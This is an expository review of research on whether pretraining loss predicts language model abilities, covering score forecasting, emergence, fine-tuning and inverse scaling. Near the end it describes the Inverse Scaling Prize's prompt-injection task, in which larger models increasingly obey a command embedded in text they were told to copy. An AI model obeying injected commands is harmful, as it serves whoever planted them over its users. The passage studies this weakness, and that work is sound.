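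The methods therefore differ considerably in how far they can lower the loss. But when Qin and colleagues plotted test results against loss on held-out text, the models fell on a single curve regardless of method. They conclude that this loss is a "sufficient statistic" for ability, meaning that once the loss is known, knowing how a model was trained would not help predict its ability.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Average accuracy on five easier tests, including HellaSwag and RACE, did follow one curve. But models this small score close to chance on GSM8K, TriviaQA and programming problems, so there the researchers measured the loss on the correct answers instead. Loss on ordinary text predicted loss on those answers, but this doesn't establish that it predicts which model can solve the problems. Both curves also average several tests, so opposite differences on individual tests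 could cancel out. And since all the text came from one corpus or from paraphrases of it, the experiment doesn't show what happens with different text.

### Deep and shallow models

Models with different shapes can differ in loss but have similar ability. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) compared two models with 3 billion parameters, trained on the same 250 billion tokens. One had 512 layers, and the other had 128 layers that were twice as wide. (They count the two parts of each standard transformer layer separately.) The wider model had the lower training loss, but the two models' average scores on 14 tests were almost the same.

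The last column of the table gives the deep model's results when Chen and Wei trained it with the wide model's learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps.

| Test | Wide model, learning rate 0.003 | Deep model, learning rate 0.006 | Deep model, learning rate 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.3 | 38.1 | 31.1 |
| MMLU (exams) | 51.5 | 52.9 | 48.1 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 65.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
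| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3 | 67.0 | 66.3 |
| Average of 14 tests | 52.2 | 52.3 | 49.4 |

Chen and Wei take the deep model's lead on GSM8K and MMLU as a sign that depth could help with complex reasoning. The last column weakens this interpretation, because the lead disappears when both models use the same learning rate. A fair test of depth would use the best learning rate for each model. Whatever the cause, the model with lower loss in the first two columns was worse at mathematics, though it scored better on HellaSwag and LAMBADA, the tests closest to ordinary text prediction.

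Chen and Wei found a similar mismatch when they compared the standard transformer with their own design, Keel, which changes how each layer's output is combined with its input. At the lowest learning rate they tried, the standard model had slightly lower training loss but averaged 49.5 on the tests, compared with 50.5 for Keel.

### Swings between neighbouring checkpoints

A one-point difference in score between two models may mean little, because scores fluctuate within a single training run. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on Japanese, English and code. The models' scores rose overall but kept moving up and down between checkpoints that were often less than a thousand training steps apart.

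Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's training, its average score was 47.7, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The standard deviation was 2.9 points on multiple-choice questions and 0.5 on mathematics. Loss usually changes little over such a short stretch late in training, so these swings are another case of unequal scores at nearly equal loss. The model's answers to many questions switched repeatedly between right and wrong, which resembles the cancellation that Mircea and colleagues found in token losses.

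Larger models' scores were not reliably steadier. Averaging the parameters of up to 20 successive checkpoints reduced the fluctuations and slightly raised most scores, which suggests that much of the fluctuation is noise around a stable level of ability.

Noise of this size could explain the one-point gap between Keel and the standard design. It is less likely to explain the 2.8-point gap on GSM8K, since the 13-billion-parameter model's mathematics scores varied much less than that, although the tests and models were different. The swings matter less for forecasting than a systematic difference would, because fitting the curve that relates loss to scores to many checkpoints can average them out.

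### How training text changes the curve

Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 nats applies only to their own text mixture and tokenizer. They suggest measuring every model's loss on the same text and correcting for differences in vocabulary.

Even when models are tested on the same text, their training text affects which skills they have at a given loss. Among Roberts and colleagues' models, the best predictors of code had the highest loss on web pages. Du and colleagues cite work by Shin and colleagues, who varied the training corpus and found that models with low perplexity weren't always good at learning from examples in a prompt.

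The single-curve experiments avoided this problem because all their training text came from one source. When the text is fixed, training seems to lower the loss on different kinds of documents in roughly the same proportions, whatever the size of the model. Changing the text changes those proportions, so the old curve no longer applies.

Released models usually differ in several ways. LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute and about a thirteenth of the parameters. Du and colleagues attribute this to more training text and better filtering. More text improves scores by lowering the loss, while better filtering can also change the score a model gets at a given loss. The MMLU scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

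A forecaster who fits a curve to one generation of models therefore has to assume that the next generation will use similar text.

### Loss before and after fine-tuning

Most people use models that developers have trained further, so loss also needs to predict what a model can do after that training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that loss sometimes ranks models in the wrong order. Weight decay, which has a standard setting of 0.1, shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. The researchers varied this setting during pretraining, kept everything else the same, and then fine-tuned the models on worked examples.

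The clearest reversal came from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens. That is 140 tokens per parameter, seven times the ratio in Chinchilla's recipe.

| Weight decay | Pretraining loss (nats) | Accuracy before fine-tuning, five language and commonsense tests | Rank after fine-tuning, six reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | 61% | 3rd |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | 60% | 1st |
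| 1.0 | 2.706 | 56% | 2nd |

Before fine-tuning, the models with lower loss scored higher. After fine-tuning, the model with the lowest loss scored worst of the three. Even the model trained with weight decay of 1.0 overtook it, despite having a loss almost 0.1 nats higher. The Chinchilla formula predicts that loss would fall by about that much with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute. The scores before and after fine-tuning come from different tests, but Han and colleagues report that stronger weight decay also helped when they fine-tuned models on language and commonsense tests.

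Loss can indicate what a base model can do now without indicating how well it will learn something new, which Han and colleagues call plasticity. They found that simple classifiers could identify a text's topic and sentiment more easily from the internal representations of models trained with stronger weight decay. Those models might therefore have less left to learn during fine-tuning. The researchers present this as a possible explanation for plasticity, because they couldn't change the representations without changing other things too.

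With only 20 tokens per parameter, the conflict was smaller. Loss was lowest at a setting between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model, and results after fine-tuning were best at 1.0. Models with lower loss generally did better after fine-tuning, but each group had at most ten or so models, too few to measure the relationship well. The largest model had 4 billion parameters. Han and colleagues accept that for very large models with long training runs, a much lower loss may matter more than plasticity.

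The earlier *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2023) also found that models with equal loss can perform differently after fine-tuning, depending on their size and training algorithm. It proposed also measuring how sharply the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Under its theory, a model whose loss rises less should transfer better. Du and colleagues object that the theory applies only to models near the lowest loss they can reach, while large language models usually finish training well above it. The objection is weaker for any recent model that is already close to the entropy floor.

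In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) found that neither loss nor flatness reliably predicted how well models would do on chemical tasks. The models were trained to fill in missing symbols in written descriptions of molecules.

### Very long pretraining

Sagawa and Kojima also examined whether more pretraining can make a model worse at later tasks. They trained a model with about 5 million parameters for four passes through its data and tested checkpoints along the way. The loss kept falling, but performance on the chemical tasks peaked before the end of the first pass. After that, the fine-tuned results levelled off. When they froze the model and trained only a simple output layer on top, results on 26 of 36 tasks tended to get worse as the pretraining loss fell.

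These models are tiny, and molecules differ from language, so the result is only a warning about what can happen. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with language models. Han and colleagues' clearest reversal also came from their longest training run, though they varied weight decay rather than training length.

A developer can respond to overtraining by changing the training settings, as Han and colleagues did, or by choosing a checkpoint based on its results after fine-tuning. Overtraining is therefore a reason not to choose base models by loss alone, but it doesn't show that lowering loss further is useless.

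### What a better base model gains from post-training

Post-training could widen or close the gap between a better base model and a weaker one. Chen and Wei trained a Keel model and a standard one on a trillion tokens each, then fine-tuned both on the same mixture of instructions. On the six tests reported for both the base and fine-tuned models, Keel led by an average of about 5 points before and after fine-tuning. On GSM8K, the standard model rose from 51.0 to 58.7 and Keel from 60.9 to 68.8, so both gained nearly 8 points. But the models also differed in design and learning rate, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of loss.

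Reinforcement learning could magnify small differences between base models more than fine-tuning does, because it can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

Raising p from 0.1 to 1 percent raises this chance from 1.6 to 15 percent, even though a single attempt still almost always fails. The probability of a particular 200-token solution rises tenfold if the loss on it falls by only (ln 10)/200, or about 0.012 nats per token. A small improvement in a base model could therefore determine whether reinforcement learning has any successful attempts to reinforce.

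This argument is about loss on solutions, which can differ from loss on ordinary text. Han and colleagues report that the benefit of stronger weight decay held across their measures after fine-tuning, which included whether any of 16 attempts was correct. A developer who chose the base model with the lowest pretraining loss might therefore have fewer correct answers to reward during reinforcement learning. Neither Han and colleagues nor Chen and Wei trained their models further with reinforcement learning, so these experiments did not test whether the lower-loss model would catch up.

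## Predicting test scores from loss

If models trained in the same way get the same scores at the same loss, a developer can use small models to forecast a large model's test score. Such a forecast estimates how much a small fall in loss will raise the score. Published forecasts have come within two points on some tests and missed by far more on others. Scoring rules and the probability that models assign to wrong answers explain some of the error, and chance differences between training runs explain more of it.

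### The two-step forecast

The usual method predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Forecasters generally use the loss on the test's correct answers, which is closer to the skill being tested than the loss on web pages. Like pretraining loss, this loss falls with compute roughly as a power law that approaches a floor. The curve from this loss to accuracy is S-shaped, because weak models score near chance and strong ones can't score above 100 percent. The forecaster fits both curves to small models and extends them to the large one.

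Here is an example with invented figures, for a multiple-choice test with four options:

L = 0.40 + 0.80 × C^−0.16

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(12(L − 0.85)))

C is compute as a multiple of the smallest model's, and L is the loss on the correct answers, measured in bits per byte. Guessing scores 25 percent. Each row of the table shows a 0.10 fall in loss.

| Fall in loss | Increase in compute | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
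|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 to 1.10 | 2.3 times | 26.1% | 28.6% |
| 0.90 to 0.80 | 4.0 times | 51.6% | 73.4% |
| 0.60 to 0.50 | 76 times | 96.4% | 98.9% |

The same fall in loss raises the score by about 22 points in the middle of the curve and by about 2 at either end. The gain at the top is small because the test has few questions left for the model to get right, so it doesn't mean the model has nearly stopped improving. A harder test's curve would be steepest at a lower loss, where scores could still rise substantially.

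Forecasts are least certain where scores rise fastest. An error of 0.02 in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy by about 4.5 points in the middle of this curve, but by only 0.3 points at a loss of 1.20. The curve's shape is also hard to infer from weak models alone. If all of a forecaster's models had losses above 1.10, their scores would lie between 26 and 29 percent, and many different curves would fit them.

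### Forecasts from 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a very accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training set. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

OpenAI also forecast a test score without predicting it from loss. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), the company used models with about a thousandth of the compute to extrapolate the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The average improved smoothly as models grew, although larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems. This is impressive evidence that a developer can predict some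 useful skills, but it comes from one company's account of one model and one test.

Gadre and colleagues found in 2024 that the average error rate over 17 tests followed a simple curve when plotted against loss on C4 web text, but individual tests were harder to predict. The same year, Meta used the two-step method for Llama 3, predicting loss on the correct answers from compute and then accuracy from that loss, but only for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

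Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used loss to predict scores on eight tests. They trained 16 "ladder" models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then used them to forecast the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 5 trillion. Training the ladder took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the two larger models. The 13-billion-parameter model used about 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model.

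| Test | Error for the 7-billion model | Error for the 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| PIQA | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| HellaSwag | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Social IQa | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Easy | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.9% | 17.5% |

The errors are percentages of the actual score. The forecasts missed by about 4 percentage points on average, and by less than 2 on the first four tests in the table. The large errors on the two ARC tests began with the loss forecast, which was too high. Errors also tended to be larger on tests where the biggest ladder model's loss fluctuated more between checkpoints.

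Loss on ordinary text sometimes predicted test scores better than loss on the correct answers. When Bhagia and colleagues used the loss on C4 instead, the prediction error for the smaller target model fell from 16.9 to 1.4 percent on ARC-Challenge but rose from 1.4 to 4.5 percent on HellaSwag. They suspect that C4 happens to resemble some of the tests, and they don't expect it to work as well for tests on other subjects.

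These results also depend on an easy test format. The researchers computed the loss on each possible answer separately and took the one with the lowest loss as the model's choice. In the more common format, the prompt lists all the options and the model replies with a letter. Models can't do this until they have several billion parameters, so a ladder of small models gives little basis for predicting how larger models will score.

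### Results from 2025 and 2026

Krajewski and colleagues left out the loss and predicted accuracy directly from compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, which the researchers rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. A and α differ for each test. This curve can also be S-shaped. The researchers fitted it to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct forecasts had an average relative error of about 2 percent, while two-step forecasts from the same runs had errors of 6 to 7 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss, which grow when the second curve converts loss into accuracy.

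Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with single-step forecasts missing by more than 30 points. The results may conflict because Bhagia's team extrapolated much further, and because Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored within 5 points of guessing. Direct forecasts were also less accurate on some harder tests, with errors of nearly 10 percent on GSM8K's school mathematics and 13 percent on one set of programming problems, compared with less than 1 percent on simple science questions.

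Loss remains relevant even though direct forecasts succeed. In Krajewski's runs, loss still tracked accuracy closely, because both improve with compute as long as the training text and method stay the same. Krajewski's models trained only on C4 improved predictably on general knowledge, but their scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. The largest runs used about an eighth of GPT-3's compute, so applying the same curves to current models would require a much longer extrapolation than the one tested.

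Poorly tuned small models can make the loss forecast itself inaccurate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters and varied training settings such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size and kept the best, no scaling law was visible. They needed 256 combinations to get an accurate scaling law. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings. Some apparent failures of scaling laws may therefore come from experiments that didn't tune the small models enough, although the researchers warn that extrapolating even a well-fitted curve compounds small errors.

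A new model or test usually needs a new fit. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the constants for one combination of model and test do not carry over to others. Post-training can also shift scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the best score models can attain with a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than the average score.

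### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

On some tests, models of very different sizes all score near chance, and then somewhat larger ones do much better. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent. They defined emergence by model size, whereas Du and colleagues define it by loss, and they counted an ability as emergent only if it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. They catalogued 137 examples, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). If abilities often appear this way, a smooth loss curve is little help in predicting what the next model will be able to do.

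Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gives each right token a probability of 0.8, it produces the whole answer 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 0.95 per token, it succeeds 60 percent of the time. The loss on the answer has fallen by only 0.17 nats per token, but the score is more than five times as high.

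An equal rise in per-token accuracy, from 0.50 to 0.65, would lift the score from 0.1 to 1.3 percent, which would look like no progress on a test with a few hundred questions. A score that gave credit for each correct token would rise by 15 points in both cases, so the chart would show no jump.

Usefulness may still jump, however. A ten-digit sum with one wrong digit is usually worthless, so the all-or-nothing score can be the one that matters to a user, even if its sudden rise has a gradual and predictable cause. Similar arithmetic applies to tasks with many steps.

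Some jumps remain even with gentler scoring, including Du and colleagues' loss thresholds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2023 analysis left 8 percent of the most abrupt BIG-Bench tasks unexplained. Berti and colleagues argue that a steep curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They would look for a mechanism inside the network that accounts for the ability and test whether intervening on it changes what the model does.

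### Probability on the wrong answers

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict from loss because they depend on how the model divides probability among the wrong options, a problem that partial credit doesn't fix. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If each of the three wrong options has a probability of 0.2, the model answers correctly. If one of them has 0.5 and the other two have 0.05 each, it answers incorrectly. The loss on the correct answer is 0.92 nats in both cases, because it depends only on the probability of the correct option.

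To see how much this matters, the researchers tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely the results on each question followed training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. That share fell to about 40 percent when they divided the probability of the correct option by the total probability of all the options, as many scoring methods do. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

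The wrong options usually become more probable with scale too, which makes sense if larger models get better at recognising plausible answers, including wrong ones. But for a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones can differ by several orders of magnitude. The average probability of wrong answers across a test doesn't help much in predicting the score, because the outcome of each question depends on whether any single wrong option is more probable than the right one.

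Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a good forecast would need a separate scaling curve for each wrong option on each question, and they leave open whether anyone can fit such curves reliably. Bhagia and colleagues' accurate forecast for MMLU suggests that these curves aren't always necessary. Over thousands of questions, average accuracy can track average loss steadily enough to extrapolate, even when results on single questions are erratic. The wrong options are a more serious obstacle to forecasting one particular ability that only a few questions test.

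### How many tasks scale predictably

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted each of the 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data separately. Only 18 of them, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, improved with a lot of noise, or stayed flat before a sudden rise. Gadre and colleagues' smooth average therefore hid many irregular curves.

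The choice of text for measuring loss also changed the conclusions, even though the models and their scores stayed the same. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection, followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on program code instead, the C4 models appeared to score much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, whether RedPajama or C4 looked like the better training text depended on which text they used to measure loss. For models with different training data, a given loss therefore doesn't correspond to a well-defined level of ability unless researchers use the same validation text.

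Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its score was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so their 39 percent figure is not a general estimate of how often forecasts fail. They counted an S-shaped rise as irregular, though a two-step forecast is designed for that shape. They also reused results from existing projects, which may share biases.

Some of the irregularity came from the experimental set-up. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre's data but improved smoothly in a second project, which presented the test differently. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, but a trend appeared over Gadre's wider range. So a forecaster has to check that a test scales smoothly under the intended conditions. A flat curve from a few models with similar losses isn't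 good evidence that lower loss won't help.

### Chance differences between training runs

Researchers usually train one model of each size, so a jump in score between two sizes could partly reflect luck. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of luck by training small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and testing them on 40-digit sums. They trained 200 models of each size, differing only in the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data.

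At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers fairly well and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result stayed low until successes outnumbered failures, then jumped. A chart with one run per size could therefore show steady progress or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the seeds. There was also a real threshold below which almost no model succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

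The two groups remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure based on loss, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain them. The researchers then looked for the same pattern in language models, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. They randomised its last attention layer and output layer, then trained it further on a mixture of 90 percent news text and 10 percent MMLU questions. Some of the 80 runs scored near zero on MMLU, and the rest scored at least 25 percent, the level of guessing. A model three times as large reliably scored about 25 percent or higher.

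The loss on MMLU answers also split into groups, but the ordinary training loss of the 80 runs formed a single smooth cluster. Runs can therefore have similar average loss even when only some of them have a particular skill. The skill here was modest, since the low-scoring models had mostly failed to relearn the multiple-choice format. The experiment also restarted only part of an existing model, and full pretraining runs might vary less or more.

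If a skill is all or nothing in this way, the expected score depends on both the chance that a run learns it and the score of the runs that do. Suppose successful runs score 90 percent and failures 5 percent, and a fall in loss raises the chance of success from 30 to 60 percent. The expected score rises from about 31 to 56 percent, but no single run scores near either number. A developer who can afford only one large run would see either almost no gain or a very large one.

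*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same randomness in the timing of learning during full pretraining. The study used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, at a different point in training for each seed. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the smallest never learned it.

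The researchers also found that several attention heads began to focus on the relevant earlier tokens at the moment of the jump. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, the earlier model could do most of what the later one could. Berti and colleagues ask for this kind of internal evidence, which is hard to explain as an artefact of scoring.

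The tasks were simple, and the researchers mostly judged each by a single prompt. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to continue the sequence. Chance may therefore matter little for skills that are easy for a model of a given size, and much more for those it can only just learn.

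## Tasks that get worse as loss falls

On some tasks, scores fall as models get better at predicting text, and the decline is too steady to be luck between training runs. Researchers call this inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) defines the term as task performance getting worse while loss on the original training objective improves. Most of the evidence compares models by size or compute, and increasing either usually lowers loss.

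Models do worse on some tasks as pretraining loss falls, and on a few of these a single model gets worse as it trains. But researchers found most of these tasks by looking for them, and many of the declines stop in larger models or disappear when the prompt includes a solved example. Lower loss therefore doesn't guarantee better results on a particular task, but these exceptions are too few to overturn the general tendency for results to improve as loss falls.

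### Likely answers and true answers

Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to what people wrote. The most likely text is usually also what a user wants, such as a true answer or one that follows an instruction. When the two differ, better prediction can make the answers worse.

Suppose that 70 percent of web pages about a health question repeat a myth and 30 percent give the right answer. A weak model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so it is right half the time, and its loss on the answer is 0.69 nats. A better model has learned the true frequencies. Its loss is 0.61 nats, the lowest possible if nothing else on the page helps predict the answer, but it scores zero rather than 50 percent if it always gives the likelier answer. More scale would help only if the model learned to tell careful sources from careless ones and the prompt called for a careful answer.

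*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. For example, "antibiotics" is one of the false answers to a question about what to take for a viral infection. The best model was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. In one of the paper's comparisons, as summarised in *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a model with 6 billion parameters was 17 percent less truthful than one with 125 million.

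Later results are more mixed. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, TruthfulQA scores fell as small models grew, then stopped falling or rose. Amin's estimates of the turning point range from 120 million parameters for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon. Phi and Qwen3, which were trained on more carefully curated text, showed no decline. The estimates are very uncertain. The one for Pythia is 3.5 billion parameters, but its interval extends past the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion. Across all eight Pythia models, TruthfulQA scores fell almost in step with rising HellaSwag scores, which makes a recovery within that range unlikely. Pythia's loss curve was smooth throughout and did not reveal the drop in TruthfulQA scores.

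*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy rose with model size in every family it tested, on both TruthfulQA and science questions. The smallest models did worse than guessing on TruthfulQA. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 22.4 percent, while guessing would have given about 26. The tested models had to state their confidence, so they had probably been post-trained, and the result may not apply to base models.

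### The Inverse Scaling Prize

To find more cases, McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize. Entrants submitted at least 300 examples of a task, an argument for its importance and charts of how GPT-3 models did on it. The organisers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task couldn't win because of a quirk of GPT-3. Most of the models had only been pretrained, and their training compute ranged from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations.

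Crowdworkers also checked a sample of the answers and agreed with at least 98 percent of them on every winning task. Without this check, anyone could have produced inverse scaling by swapping the right and wrong answers on an ordinary test.

The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes, and the organisers awarded no second or grand prizes. They thought many entrants hadn't sufficiently shown that failure on their tasks would matter in practice.

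| Task | What the model should do | Proposed cause of the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its mistakes | Memorised text |
| Memo Trap | End a famous saying with an unusual word | Memorised text |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Memorised text |
| Prompt Injection | Treat a command inside the input as ordinary text | Memorised text |
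| Modus Tollens | Recognise a valid deduction | Imitation of flawed text |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Easier distractor task |
| NeQA | Answer questions that contain "not" | Easier distractor task |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Easier distractor task |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the new fact that would help answer a question | Easier distractor task |
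| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Misleading examples |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after a run of similar ones | Misleading examples |

Memorised text can override an instruction. One Memo Trap prompt contains an instruction to write a quote that ends in "heavy", followed by the words "Absence makes the heart grow". The correct next word is "heavy", but the proverb ends in "fonder". Knowing the proverb lowers the loss on ordinary text, because people nearly always finish it the usual way. In most series of models, accuracy on Memo Trap fell with every increase in scale.

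Models can also learn people's mistakes. In one Modus Tollens example, the premises are that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. The model must answer whether it is correct to conclude that he has no pet. The conclusion is correct, but people often get such deductions wrong, so the training text may contain many examples of the mistake. In most model series, small models scored close to 100 percent and large ones close to zero. However, the right answer to all 1,236 examples is "yes", so a general shift from "yes" to "no" on such prompts would cause the same collapse even if the models reasoned no worse.

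In the distractor cases, an easier task resembles the real one. One NeQA question asks what a beagle is not a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". Small models answer roughly at random. Larger ones connect beagles with dogs but miss the "not", so they score below chance.

Correct examples can mislead a model too. A Hindsight Neglect prompt describes ten bets and says whether each was a good decision. The good bets all win and the bad ones all lose. In the final question, David takes a bet with a 94 percent chance of losing $50 and a 6 percent chance of winning $5, and he wins. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so he shouldn't have taken it. Small models answer roughly at random, while larger ones follow the pattern in the examples and call the bet a good decision because it won.

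McKenzie and colleagues found related results in earlier studies. In one, researchers asked Codex models, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on Python code, to continue programs containing subtle bugs. The bugs reduced the performance of larger models more than that of smaller ones, presumably because buggy code in the training text tends to precede more buggy code. But the larger models still wrote correct programs more often than the smaller ones, so this isn't inverse scaling in the strict sense.

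### Declines that reverse in larger models

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven winning tasks. The largest model had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training compute of the largest models in the contest. On six of the tasks, performance fell with model size and then rose again, a pattern they call U-shaped scaling. Performance improved throughout on Repetitive Algebra and kept getting worse on the other four tasks.

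"Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped" proposes that each task contains a distractor task. Small models can do neither the distractor task nor the real one. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, which leads them to the wrong answer. Large models can ignore the distractor and do the real task.

A simple calculation shows how this could work on a test with two options. Let t be the probability that a model does the real task. If it doesn't, let d be the probability that it does the distractor task instead of guessing. Its accuracy is

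t + (1 − t)(1 − d)/2

A small model with t = 0 and d = 0 scores 50 percent, a medium model with t = 0.1 and d = 0.8 scores 19 percent, and a large model with t = 0.9 and d = 1 scores 90 percent. The chance of doing the real task, t, rises with each step in size, even when the score falls between the small and medium models.

Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and didn't test it. McKenzie and colleagues replied that the larger PaLM models still did worse than small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the same problem on several tasks. Each of their curves has only four points, at 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so a single model could account for the upturn. A U-shaped curve is evidence that performance doesn't keep declining with scale, but the largest model may still perform worse than the smallest.

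Changing the prompt made a large difference. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, the four remaining downward trends became U-shaped or flat. When the example also showed step-by-step reasoning, PaLM's accuracy on Modus Tollens was almost perfect at every size, and its accuracy on NeQA and Into the Unknown rose with size. A model that succeeds after one example evidently already had the ability, but the original prompt didn't bring it out. Users who don't supply examples still face the declines. Examples can also hurt performance, as they did for all the models that McKenzie and colleagues tested this way on Sig Figs.

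Prompt Injection follows the opposite pattern, an inverted U. The prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalise sentences and not to follow any instructions in them. The last sentence contains a command. Small models can't do the task, but models trained with about 10²¹ operations follow the examples and treat the command as text. Larger models increasingly obey it, so a forecast based only on the smaller models would have wrongly predicted steady improvement. The score is the loss on the right output, so part of the decline could reflect greater confidence in the wrong output. McKenzie and colleagues thought this weakness was especially likely to persist with scale, because ordinary pretraining doesn't separate instructions from other text, though developers could train models on text that marks the difference.

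### Getting worse during training

Comparisons between models of different sizes can't show whether lower loss or size itself causes a decline. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities*, provide the closest test because they followed individual models through training, when loss falls but the number of parameters stays the same. They tested eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens. The twelve tests were ten of the prize tasks and two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA.

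Accuracy clearly fell during training on five of the tasks: both versions of TruthfulQA, Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap and Pattern Match Suppression. It fell more steeply in larger models. On three other tasks, accuracy fell only in the largest one or two models. The 12-billion-parameter model was among the best at Resisting Correction before its accuracy dropped.

| Task | PaLM performance as size increased | Pythia accuracy as training continued |
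|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Fell, then rose | Fell in the largest model |
| Memo Trap | Fell, then rose | Fell |
| Redefine | Fell | Fell in the two largest models |
| Prompt Injection | Fell | Not tested |
| Modus Tollens | Fell, then rose | No clear pattern |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Fell | Fell |
| NeQA | Fell, then rose | No clear pattern |
| Sig Figs | Fell, then rose | No clear pattern |
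| Into the Unknown | Fell | No clear pattern |
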